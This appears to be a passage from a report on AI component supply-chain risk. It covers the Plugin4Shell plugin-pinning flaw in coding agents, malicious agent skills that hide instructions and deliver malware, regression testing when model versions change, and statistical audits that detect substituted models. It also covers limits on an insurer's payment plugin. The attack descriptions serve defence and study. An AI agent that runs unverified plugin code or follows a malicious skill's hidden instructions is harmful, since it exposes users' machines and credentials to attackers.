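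AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which Nevo, Hoffman and Dor Granat published on 17 September 2026, showed that four leading coding agents didn't verify that they had installed the pinned version of a plugin. The agents requested that version by its hash and ran whatever Git returned. Somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. A hash protects a user only if the agent compares it with the code it receives, and these agents used it only to name the version they wanted.

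Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin with a malicious one without the user clicking anything. AIR built working attacks in May and told the vendors in June. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises this work.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
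| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix for the program when AIR published the flaw |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the program without a fix and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that Copilot still had no fix on 21 September. Teams using Claude Code or Codex only had to update, while teams using Gemini CLI had to move to another agent.

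In AIR's headline, "millions of agents affected" means agents that had the flaw, not agents that somebody attacked. An attacker also needed control of a plugin's repository, which is an obstacle, but not a very high one. AIR's previous study described the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills already in use, and the October attacker used a stolen token to gain control of LiteLLM's repository.

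AIR argues that no marketplace could fully solve the problem, because the comparison has to happen inside the agent. That seems right, since a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but not the form that worked on Gemini CLI. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were safe, a claim readers should treat as advertising until someone else tests it.

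Many plugins aren't pinned at all. Red Hat describes plugins with no fixed version and no hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. A single bad commit then reaches everyone who installs the plugin until someone removes that commit.

### How many skills are malicious

*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), an October analysis by the malware-checking service VirusTotal, covers 35,878 submitted skills. That figure includes every skill VirusTotal analysed, not only the malicious ones. Submitted skills are not a random sample of the skills people use. Users may submit mainly skills they distrust, which would make malicious skills look too common, while a marketplace that submitted everything it listed would lower the malicious share.

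In February, VirusTotal reported hundreds of "actively malicious" skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that had suddenly become popular (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). Attackers had disguised the skills as helpful automation and used them to deliver malware, including programs that steal information or let an outsider control the computer. By November, the security company Acronis had counted more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that delivered malware to Windows and macOS (Pogorelec, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026).

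Estimating how common such skills are requires both the number found and the number examined. The security company Snyk gives both in its *Technical Report* (2026). ESET's figures appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), and Trent cites a third analysis.

| Analysis | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
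| ESET | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| The analysis that Trent cites | Nearly 100,000 | 157 | About 0.16% |

The highest share is about twelve times the lowest. Some of the difference may come from which skills each group collected and when, but how each group defined a "dangerous" skill matters at least as much. Snyk found a critical issue in 13.4% of the skills in its sample, seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. Critical issues include exposed passwords and keys, which a careless but honest author can leave in a file. ESET labelled about 25,000 skills suspicious, or 2.8%. AIR filters out roughly 27% of the add-ons it finds online, according to SiliconANGLE, but a company can have many reasons to reject an add-on.

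Even experts can struggle to tell whether a skill is malicious. ESET examined a group of "debugging helper" skills that tried to open remote-control connections, but only within the local network, which looked more like a lab test than an attack. The same skills also downloaded scripts that led to the theft of login keys and the installation of a cryptocurrency miner.

A count of malicious skills can also exaggerate the number of attackers. One attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157 malicious skills in the analysis that Trent cites. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that began in July and, by AIR's count, was still present in 487 public repositories on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that a GitHub user can make with one click. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered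 them with a stolen token.

Downloads are an even worse measure of victims. TechRadar reports that Zenity found one family of malicious skills had been downloaded 1.7 million times. As with LiteLLM, repeated downloads by automated pipelines inflate such figures. Security companies also download skills to study them, and some people install a skill and never use it. If an attacker added the malicious code later, earlier users downloaded a harmless version, although some may have received the malicious one through an update. The number of people who lost something could be a small fraction of 1.7 million, and nobody has published a good estimate.

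The counts probably miss some malicious skills as well. A scanner that reads only the skill file would miss the page behind AIR's link. ThreatRoundup notes that one skill from the November campaign was still on a public marketplace and had passed three security audits. Zenity now runs skills in a contained environment and watches what they do, which should catch more, but a skill can still change after the test. Skills that are safe alone can also be harmful together, for example if one reads confidential letters and another publishes text on the web.

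Marketplaces that look official can also carry malicious extensions. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that an attacker published a fake Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the coding tool Cursor. The extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it.

If the insurer picked ten skills at random, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 2% at the lowest of the three measured rates and 18% at the highest. The June experiment showed that relying on stars and clean scans improves little on a random choice. Hoppe advises people to write their own skills, which the insurer could easily do for its claims assistant. Unlike a well-tested database, a skill for water damage is only a page or two of instructions, and the people best able to write it already work in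 the claims department.

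## Testing a component when its supplier changes it

The insurer can write its own skills, but it has to use its hosted model as the provider supplies it. When the provider retires the pinned version, the team must test a replacement and decide whether to adopt it. The provider's announcement will probably report higher benchmark scores. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that such scores help a team choose a model but don't show that it suits a product, because the benchmarks contain none of the product's own data or rules. A higher average score on the insurer's own letters can also mislead the team.

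### Better on average, worse on some letters

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the team has 1,000 past letters for which claims handlers have recorded the correct recommendation, and runs both versions on all of them.

| Type of letter | Letters | Old version right | New version right | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
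|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, one sum | 700 | 640 | 672 | 8 | 40 |
| Typed, several sums | 200 | 170 | 174 | 12 | 16 |
| Handwritten | 100 | 90 | 74 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 40 | 60 |

Average accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the new version gets 40 letters wrong that the old one got right. Half of those are handwritten, and accuracy on handwritten letters falls from 90% to 74%.

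The 40 new mistakes may do more harm than the 60 corrections do good, because the team designed the product to handle the old version's mistakes. If the old version often confused a deposit with the sum claimed, the insurer's program probably already has a person review letters that list several sums. Nobody has written a check for handwritten letters, because the old version read them well enough.

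Some mistakes are also worse than others. Cox's formula accounts for this by multiplying the cost of each bad outcome by its probability, but it works only when every failure can be assigned a cost. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds a fixed ceiling for the kinds of failure that can't sensibly be assigned one. Under this scheme, no number of better-drafted letters could make up for leaking a policyholder's medical details.

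Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips, the questions an old model got right and its replacement got wrong, in real updates of small open-weight models. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on 3,000 exam questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. But the new model got 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong (29.3%). On school mathematics problems, the same update produced only 31 negative flips among 1,196 previously correct answers (2.6%).

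The 29.3% isn't a forecast for a claims assistant, because the models had to answer the exam questions without reasoning first. The old model got fewer than half of them right, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. Answers to these questions did flip more often where the old model had been unsure. That pattern was weaker on mathematics and weaker still on programming, where a model could be confident and its answer could still flip.

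Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs that a program could use to send risky requests back to the old model. No single sign worked for every task and update. In three trials that sent 10% of requests back, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain came from a set of 164 programming problems, so it amounts to about three problems. Sending requests back also loses some of the new model's improvements.

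The insurer's search model can also cause negative flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with learned search models, using 6,484 questions for which the keyword search had found a relevant passage in its top ten results. One of the new models, BGE, lost the passage for 143 of them. Only 24 of the 143 went from a right final answer to a wrong one, mostly because the model that wrote the answers had already been getting the others wrong. A test of search alone would therefore exaggerate the immediate damage, but most of the lost passages would go unnoticed if only final answers were tested, and they could start to matter once a better model writes the answers.

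### Written requirements and a gate

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to accept an update. The deployer first writes numerical requirements for the model's behavior. It then groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the model's name and the time. Finally, it compares each group's results with its requirement. If any group falls short, a gate blocks the update until someone reviews it.

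Their example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some that are mandatory. All its JSON must have the right format, and none of its code may fail a security check. A high score in one group can't compensate for a low score in another. The claims team might write requirements like these:

| Risk | Test letters | Requirement for the new version |
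|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | Letters with deposits, quotes and earlier claims | At least 98% of sums correct, and none ten or more times too high |
| Refusal | Burglaries with violence, injuries, deaths | No refusals |
| Wrong cover | Losses close to the start or end of a policy | At least as many right clauses as the old version |
| Unfair delay | Handwritten letters | No more than two percentage points worse than the old version |

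In the worked example, the result in the last row would block the update even though the average improved. The team could then reword its prompt, send handwritten letters to a person, or keep using the old version for those letters while the provider still offers it, and then test again.

Tests can block a supplier's change only if the team decides when the change happens, as it does with a snapshot. With an alias or a silent update, the same tests can only detect problems after the change has taken effect.

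Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, checking input data, and structured output such as JSON, and ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's web interface. Login and database functions stayed stable across models, while the JSON tasks varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next.

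The trial shows that a small team can write such requirements and find violations of them. It doesn't show how often the gate would stop a harmful update or block a harmless one. The researchers used a web interface that doesn't show exact versions or let users keep the settings constant, and a product would call a different service. Some comparisons were between a small model and a large one, which differ more than two successive versions usually do. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition. They suggest that an unannounced change caused the failure on the second day, but they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it.

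### How many letters are enough

Suppose the true accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, which for 50,000 letters a year means 1,500 more mistakes. A test can go wrong by missing this fall or by reporting a fall that hasn't happened. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real change the test's power, and the chance of a false alarm its significance level. For a power of 80% and a level of 5%, the number of letters needed for each version is roughly

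*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.90 and 0.87, this gives 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 letters per version. The formula assumes that each version gets its own random set of letters. Much of the variation then comes from the luck of the draw, because one set may contain more hard letters than the other.

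Running both versions on the same letters removes that luck. Letters that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. If a share *b* of letters goes from right to wrong and a share *c* from wrong to right, the fall in accuracy is *d* = *b* − *c*, and the number needed is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*b* + *c* − *d*²) / *d*²

With *b* = 5% and *c* = 2%, about 600 letters are enough. At two minutes a letter, a claims handler could record the right answers in 20 hours, and the team could use them again for the next update. The test needs fewer letters only if the two versions make many of the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, *b* would be 0.90 × 0.13 = 11.7% and *c* would be 0.10 × 0.87 = 8.7%, and the formula would give 1,770 again.

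The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 letters in the example. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 100 letters on which they disagree would be as likely to favour one as the other. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would happen about 6% of the time, so the improvement in the average could still be luck. For the handwritten letters, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would happen less than 0.2% of the time. The evidence for the decline on handwritten letters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the average improvement, although it comes from a tenth of the letters.

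A team that checks many groups will also get more false alarms. With 20 unrelated groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To reduce false alarms, the team can retest any flagged group on new letters before blocking the update.

Requirements such as "no refusals" need a different calculation, because a test can't prove that something never happens. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, no model got more than five runs of 25 prompts, which produce 125 responses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹²⁵. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 2.4%, so a perfect result is compatible with 1,200 failures in 50,000 letters. The team would need about 3,000 letters without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

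Runs of the same prompt aren't independent, though, because a model that reads a letter correctly once will probably read it correctly again. If the five runs of each prompt always agreed, the 125 runs would give only as much information as 25, and the limit would rise from 2.4% to about 11%. Repeated runs show whether the model gives a stable answer to a particular letter, but the team should spend its money on new letters to learn how the model handles letters in general.

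### Is it still the same model?

These tests are useful only if customers get the model that the team tested. That is hardest to know when the deployer gets the model through a reseller. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) recounts a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave replies that didn't statistically match those from Meta's published weights.

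Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the obvious checks for a changed model fail. When asked what they were, models named their family and developer at best, and one line in the system prompt could often change the answer. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing, at about 50%, when telling a model from its 8-bit copy. Benchmarks barely separated the two either. Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% on one set of exam questions and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Comparing replies word for word raises an alarm whether or not the model has changed. Even with random token choice turned off, the replies of various services to 100 requests never exactly matched those of a copy on the researchers' own machines.

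Statistical tests look for differences larger than this ordinary variation. One kind compares samples of output. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy, and for each pair of replies counts the positions where both have the same token. The test then computes

*D* = (average matches within the service's replies) + (average matches within the copy's replies) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

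If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be near zero. To see how large *D* gets by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recomputes *D* each time. Cai and colleagues tried this on large Llama models. When a fifth of the replies came from an 8-bit copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy.

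Token probabilities contain much more information than the tokens themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect changes in a model. The method sends a service the letter "x", requests one token, and records the probabilities of the most likely candidates. It repeats this several times, because the probabilities fluctuate, and compares the averages with earlier ones. The paper tests the method on 290 slightly altered models. Given a random pair of altered and unaltered models, the method scores the altered one higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for sample comparison and 50% for guessing. An hourly check would cost $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for sample comparison.

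Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the four providers they asked gave details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method needs probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by using prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, which is detectable from the text alone. They report accuracy comparable to that of the best probability-based methods.

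*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a service is running the same model as a local copy. The test uses ordinary prompts, which a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from the local copy. The auditor scores each reply by how far down its tokens appear in the local copy's list of likely tokens, then ranks the service's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the service's reply is as likely to come 3rd as 50th or 97th, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly.

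Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over every share of substituted traffic from none to all. For 4-bit copies of three models, this average was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than sample comparison's for each model. For 8-bit copies it was between 0.05 and 0.13, and a test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The rank test was less sensitive to trivial differences than sample comparison, which flagged Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, sample comparison flagged the service in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%.

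Honest services may use different randomness settings, add a default system prompt, or discourage repeated words, usually without documenting it. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted both sample comparison and the rank test so that these differences wouldn't cause false alarms. Neither test then detected a service that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Their new method corrects for any overall shift in how surprising the replies are, then counts the individual replies that still look very unlikely. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 ordinary honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

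But for one service that supplied the previous release of the same model, the method's power on long replies never exceeded 7%, even when that service produced a quarter of the replies. A provider's quiet return to an older version might be similarly hard to detect. Like the rank test, the method also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on most of the models that an insurer would rent.

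For models with secret weights, an auditor can compare a service's answers with those from the provider's own API. Bruckner asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models don't choose evenly, and their preferences help identify them. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. In a study of 165 models, the full set of questions wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A cheaper version with 240 short queries had an error rate of 9.5%. The impostors were different models, not slight revisions of the same one, and Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and detected all 155 substitutions it tried, with no false alarms in 16 controls. By the same calculation as for refusals, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of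 up to 17%.

The insurer rents the model directly from the provider, so it has no independent reference. It can still record the model's one-word answers on the day it tests its letters, and repeat the questions every day. This would reveal some later changes, but not whether the model was originally the advertised one. The probability test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which might not affect any claim, so an alarm doesn't mean that the product has got worse. It is sensible to run the short check daily and to run all the test letters when it finds a change.

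Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence than statistics. Cai and colleagues describe chips that can certify which program and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. However, the provider has to offer the hardware, and customers have to trust the chip's maker.

### What testing cannot reach

Some faults are too rare for any test the insurer could practically run to catch reliably. If one letter in 10,000 sets off a fault, a test of 1,000 letters has about a 10% chance of including such a letter, while a year's 50,000 letters will include about five. A backdoor's trigger may never appear in ordinary letters.

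Periodic tests can also miss faults that occur between them. A weekly test has at most a two in seven chance of running during a two-day fault. Even if it does, it may miss the fault if only some requests are affected, as with Anthropic's routing error in 2025. Badagi and colleagues recommend continuous testing for this reason. More frequent tests shorten the gaps but cost more, and each extra test could raise a false alarm.

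The team cannot write test letters for cases that nobody has foreseen. The insurer's test letters come from past claims, so they may include none about a fire in an electric scooter's battery and none written by a policyholder's own AI agent. Programmers have established ways to choose test cases for code, such as trying values at the edges of the permitted range, but Chishti and colleagues point out that no equivalent exists for prompts in ordinary language. The team can have a claims handler check 50 random letters a week and add the surprising ones to the test set. That covers only about 5% of the year's letters, and the assistant may already have paid the first scooter-fire claim before the handler sees it.

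## Keeping a component's failure from becoming the product's failure

Some faults will get past every test, so the insurer also has to limit what a faulty part can do. Engineers who build rockets, aircraft and medical devices have worked on this problem for decades, because they also depend on parts somebody else designed for another purpose.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

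Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its angle and movement, one active and one ready to take over. Their software was almost the same as on Ariane 4. One step converted a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too big and the conversion failed. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four but not this one, partly to save computing time and partly because they thought it had a large safety margin.

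Ariane 5 didn't need the calculation. It aligned the units before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently, but the engineers kept the feature, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The designers had assumed that any error meant broken hardware, so the unit was supposed to shut down and let its backup take over. But the backup ran the same code on the same flight and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go.

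Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, because the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. The full simulations used software stand-ins for the units. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

An insurer can repeat most of these mistakes without noticing. It might keep a payment rule written for an older fraud score, or let its program treat a model's apology as data. The Board recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, and wrote that "exceptional behaviour must be confined".

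### Software of unknown provenance

Makers of medical devices use an international standard, IEC 62304, which calls outside code "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers any part developed for general use rather than for a medical device, such as a database. It also covers any older part without adequate records of its development, even if the code comes from another of the company's own projects.

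The standard allows SOUP, but the device maker must write down what it needs from the part and test for that, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. For an operating system, this might be only disk access and parallel processing. The maker also records the exact version and the hardware and software that the part requires, and watches published bug reports for anything that could affect the device. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021), in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems*, argue that an outside machine-learning model is SOUP too, whether the device includes it as a library, calls it as a service or loads it as data.

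A downloaded model fits this scheme fairly well, since the maker can keep the file and test it. A hosted model fits badly because the maker can't record an exact version if the provider can change which model a name refers to, and there is seldom a proper bug list to watch. Stirbu and colleagues also want the supplier to describe the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions it produces. But Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that device companies may have limited access to this information, even though the outside model can influence refusals, output format and versions.

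The standard's most useful idea for an insurer is its assumption about failure. Kaestner, in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, splits the probability of harm into two factors:

*P*(harm) = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and *P*₂ is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. When a maker decides how strictly to develop its software, it has to assume a 100% probability that the software will fail. Protective measures can lower the software's safety class only if they are effective and sit outside the software. Kaestner, who worked on the standard, points out that nobody can confidently estimate the probability of a software failure. Nobody can confidently estimate it for a hosted model that may change next week, either.

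Newer guidance hasn't closed the gap. A technical specification that ISO (2026) published in June covers the risks of machine learning in medical devices but excludes large language models and generative AI. The draft second edition of IEC 62304, described on BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304* page, covers AI software but not the validation of its "emergent characteristics", which is where most of the difficulty lies. In July 2026 the Johner Institute thought this edition might not appear until 2029.

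The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which regulates medical devices, issued a discussion paper on generative AI in August. It asks 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever made the model inside it. The FDA paper also asks how makers should detect a supplier's changes. US law already lets a maker agree on a plan for certain changes in advance and then make them without a new application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That helps with changes the maker plans, but changes may also come from the model's developer (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA paper suggests that developers could voluntarily send the agency confidential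 files about their models, for use when it reviews devices built on them (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagree with one another.

Operators of power plants and waterworks have somewhat more definite advice on using AI in industrial control systems. It comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in several countries. Its final section stresses human decisions, failsafes and the detection of unusual behaviour, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

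The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes how the FDA's paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. These documents don't apply to insurance claims, but by the same two criteria the payment plugin is riskier than the assistant. If the assistant drafts a hundred bad recommendations for a claims handler, the insurer may lose only an afternoon, whereas it may never recover a payment that has left the bank.

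### Putting limits on the payment plugin

Suppose the hosted model now controls the plugin. The assistant handles 200 letters a day, and half of them lead to automatic payments averaging £500, which comes to £50,000 a day. The team assumes that the model will at some point ask for any payment at all, and sets these rules:

| Safeguard | Rule | Most the insurer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The plugin's key works on one account, which staff top up to £75,000 each morning. The payment service refuses any single payment above £2,000. | £75,000 a day, even if a thief has the key |
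| Isolation | The gateway library runs on its own machine, without the payment key. | No more than a false reply from the model could cost |
| Monitor | A short program checks each payment against the insurer's records and can block it. | £2,000 on one claim |
| Delay | Payments wait until the next working morning, and any handler can cancel them. | Nothing, if somebody notices the same day |
| Human approval | One handler approves payments above £2,000, and two approve those above £20,000. They go out from a separate account. | £20,000 for one handler's mistake |
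| Fallback | A backup model can authorise up to £500. If it fails too, letters wait for staff. | £500 on one claim |

Least privilege means giving each part only the access its job requires. Here the payment service enforces the limit, so the limit still works if the insurer's own program is wrong. Suppose the service switches from pence to pounds without notice. The model requests a payment of 50000, meaning £500, and a check in the insurer's program also treats the figure as pence and lets it through. The service treats it as £50,000 and refuses. Only claims of £20 or less would get past the limit, and the team would see from the sudden rise in refusals that something had changed.

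Isolation stops an attacker who controls one part of a system from reaching the rest. The gateway needs to contact only the model providers and the insurer's program, so the team can block its other network connections. That rule would have stopped the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 from sending stolen keys to the attackers' address. The gateway also needs its own machine, or at least its own Python installation, because the malware could run inside every Python program that shared the installation. Isolation doesn't make the gateway's output trustworthy, because an attacker who controls the gateway can still change the sum or the account number in the model's reply. The insurer's program therefore has to check every reply as untrusted input.

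The monitor does this checking. Johner Institute says critical systems typically pair a control unit with a monitoring unit. The control unit can be complicated because the monitor can override it. For the claims assistant, the monitor looks up the policy and confirms that it was in force, the sum is within its cover, the policyholder had already registered the account, and nobody has already paid the claim. The last check stops the second payment when the model mistakes "queued" for a failure. If a record is missing or the database doesn't answer, the monitor blocks the payment. Gemini CLI's optional safety check instead allowed an action when it got no readable reply.

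A monitor like this might take a hundred lines of code, and a programmer can test its limit exactly, with payments of £2,000.00 and £2,000.01. But it can't read a letter, so it will still pass a payment within that limit when the model has mistaken a deposit for the sum claimed.

Delay helps with mistakes that somebody notices soon. If a fault begins on Monday and someone spots it on Wednesday, Monday's and Tuesday's payments have gone, which is at most £150,000. In general the loss is at most

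(*d* − 1) × £75,000

where *d* is the working day on which somebody notices. A thief who has the key can skip the delay unless the payment service enforces it as well.

None of these limits stops a small, steady error. If the model overpays by £50 on each of 100 claims a day, the insurer loses £5,000 a day and £1.25 million over 250 working days, though every payment stays within the rules. To catch the error, the team would have to watch the average payment. If single payments typically vary by about £400 around the mean, the average of one day's 100 payments varies by about £40 by chance, which hides a £50 rise. The average of a week's 500 payments varies by only about £18, so the rise would probably show within a week or two. By then the insurer would have lost between £25,000 and £50,000, instead of £1.25 million over the year.

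Having a person approve every payment doesn't work well. At two minutes each, checking the 100 automatic payments takes a handler more than three hours a day. If the model misreads one sum in a thousand, the handler will find one mistake every two weeks, and few people would still be reading carefully by the third month. It makes more sense to have handlers approve only the large payments and the first payment to any new account, with the letter on the screen beside the sum. The insurer can also deliberately insert a few wrong payments and count how many the handlers stop.

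### Falling back to another model, or to none

The right response to a failure depends on whether the product has a safe state. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. A rocket has no such safe state, so the inquiry into Ariane 5 recommended that a sensor should never stop sending its best estimate (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board). That would be bad advice for the payment plugin. If the assistant isn't sure of the sum, it should pay nothing and pass the letter to a person.

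Paying nothing while the model is down is safe only for a limited time. A family with no heating may need money for a hotel tonight, so the insurer needs an emergency phone line that works without the model. Most letters can wait. The Claude outage of 3 September 2026 lasted nearly three hours, and the insurer would have received about 70 letters in that time. Its staff could have handled the urgent ones and left the rest until the model was working again.

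This makes a backup model less valuable than it appears. It keeps the assistant running, but it may read letters differently, and the team has usually tested it less. The lower £500 limit accounts for that. A chatbot that helps customers at midnight gains more from a backup model, because no staff are there to take over.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Programmers were checking one program with another long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters assumed that the teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

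Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

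In 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the causes were easy mistakes to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the middle point can be listed first or second. Although the programmers came from different places, they found the same parts of the problem hard.

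The experiment's figures don't support the common claim that it proved redundancy doesn't work. The table gives averages for programs picked at random from the 27, calculated from the published counts.

| Arrangement | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

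If two programs have to agree, at most 13 wrong answers in a million get through, compared with 702 for one program. That is a large improvement, though about 36 times worse than if the programs failed independently. The exact ratios depend on the students who wrote the programs, and a single program caused about half of all the failures. Knight and Leveson rejected only the assumption of independence and wrote that N-version programming might still work. They later defended the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they complained that the method's supporters had misdescribed their experiment.

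The problem is worse for very reliable systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that the programs in such systems fail independently. Testers would need to see enough joint failures to count them, and these systems rarely fail.

N-version programming has come back because language models write programs so cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Versions from one model will probably share more mistakes than those written by the 27 students, who had different educations, since even models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

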